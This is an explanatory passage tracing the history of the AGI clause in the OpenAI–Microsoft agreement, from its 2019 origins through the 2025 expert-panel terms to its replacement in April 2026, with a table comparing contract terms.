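For years, the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied commercial rights to a claim that OpenAI had achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the idea to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract. A 2023 agreement reportedly said that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

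A sum of money is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it measures neither performance nor generality. A narrow system that chooses advertisements could in principle earn that much, while a very capable general system might not if competitors offered something similar for less.

Because the decision was OpenAI's alone, Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration, which Fortune (2025) describes as a possible way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights. The companies changed this on October 28, 2025. Under the terms in OpenAI (2025), an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI, but several other terms still depended on the panel:

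| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, with a cap on the total |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

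In February 2026, Microsoft published a joint statement with OpenAI describing the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it as unchanged. On April 27, the companies replaced the arrangement. Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) both announced, OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Neither announcement mentions AGI or an expert panel, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies.

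If OpenAI had formally declared AGI under the October terms, the panel would have had to choose between definitions that give different answers, and its choice could have ended the revenue payments. But when Brockman announced the AGI era in September 2026, OpenAI owed Microsoft the same share of its revenue whether or not Astra was AGI.
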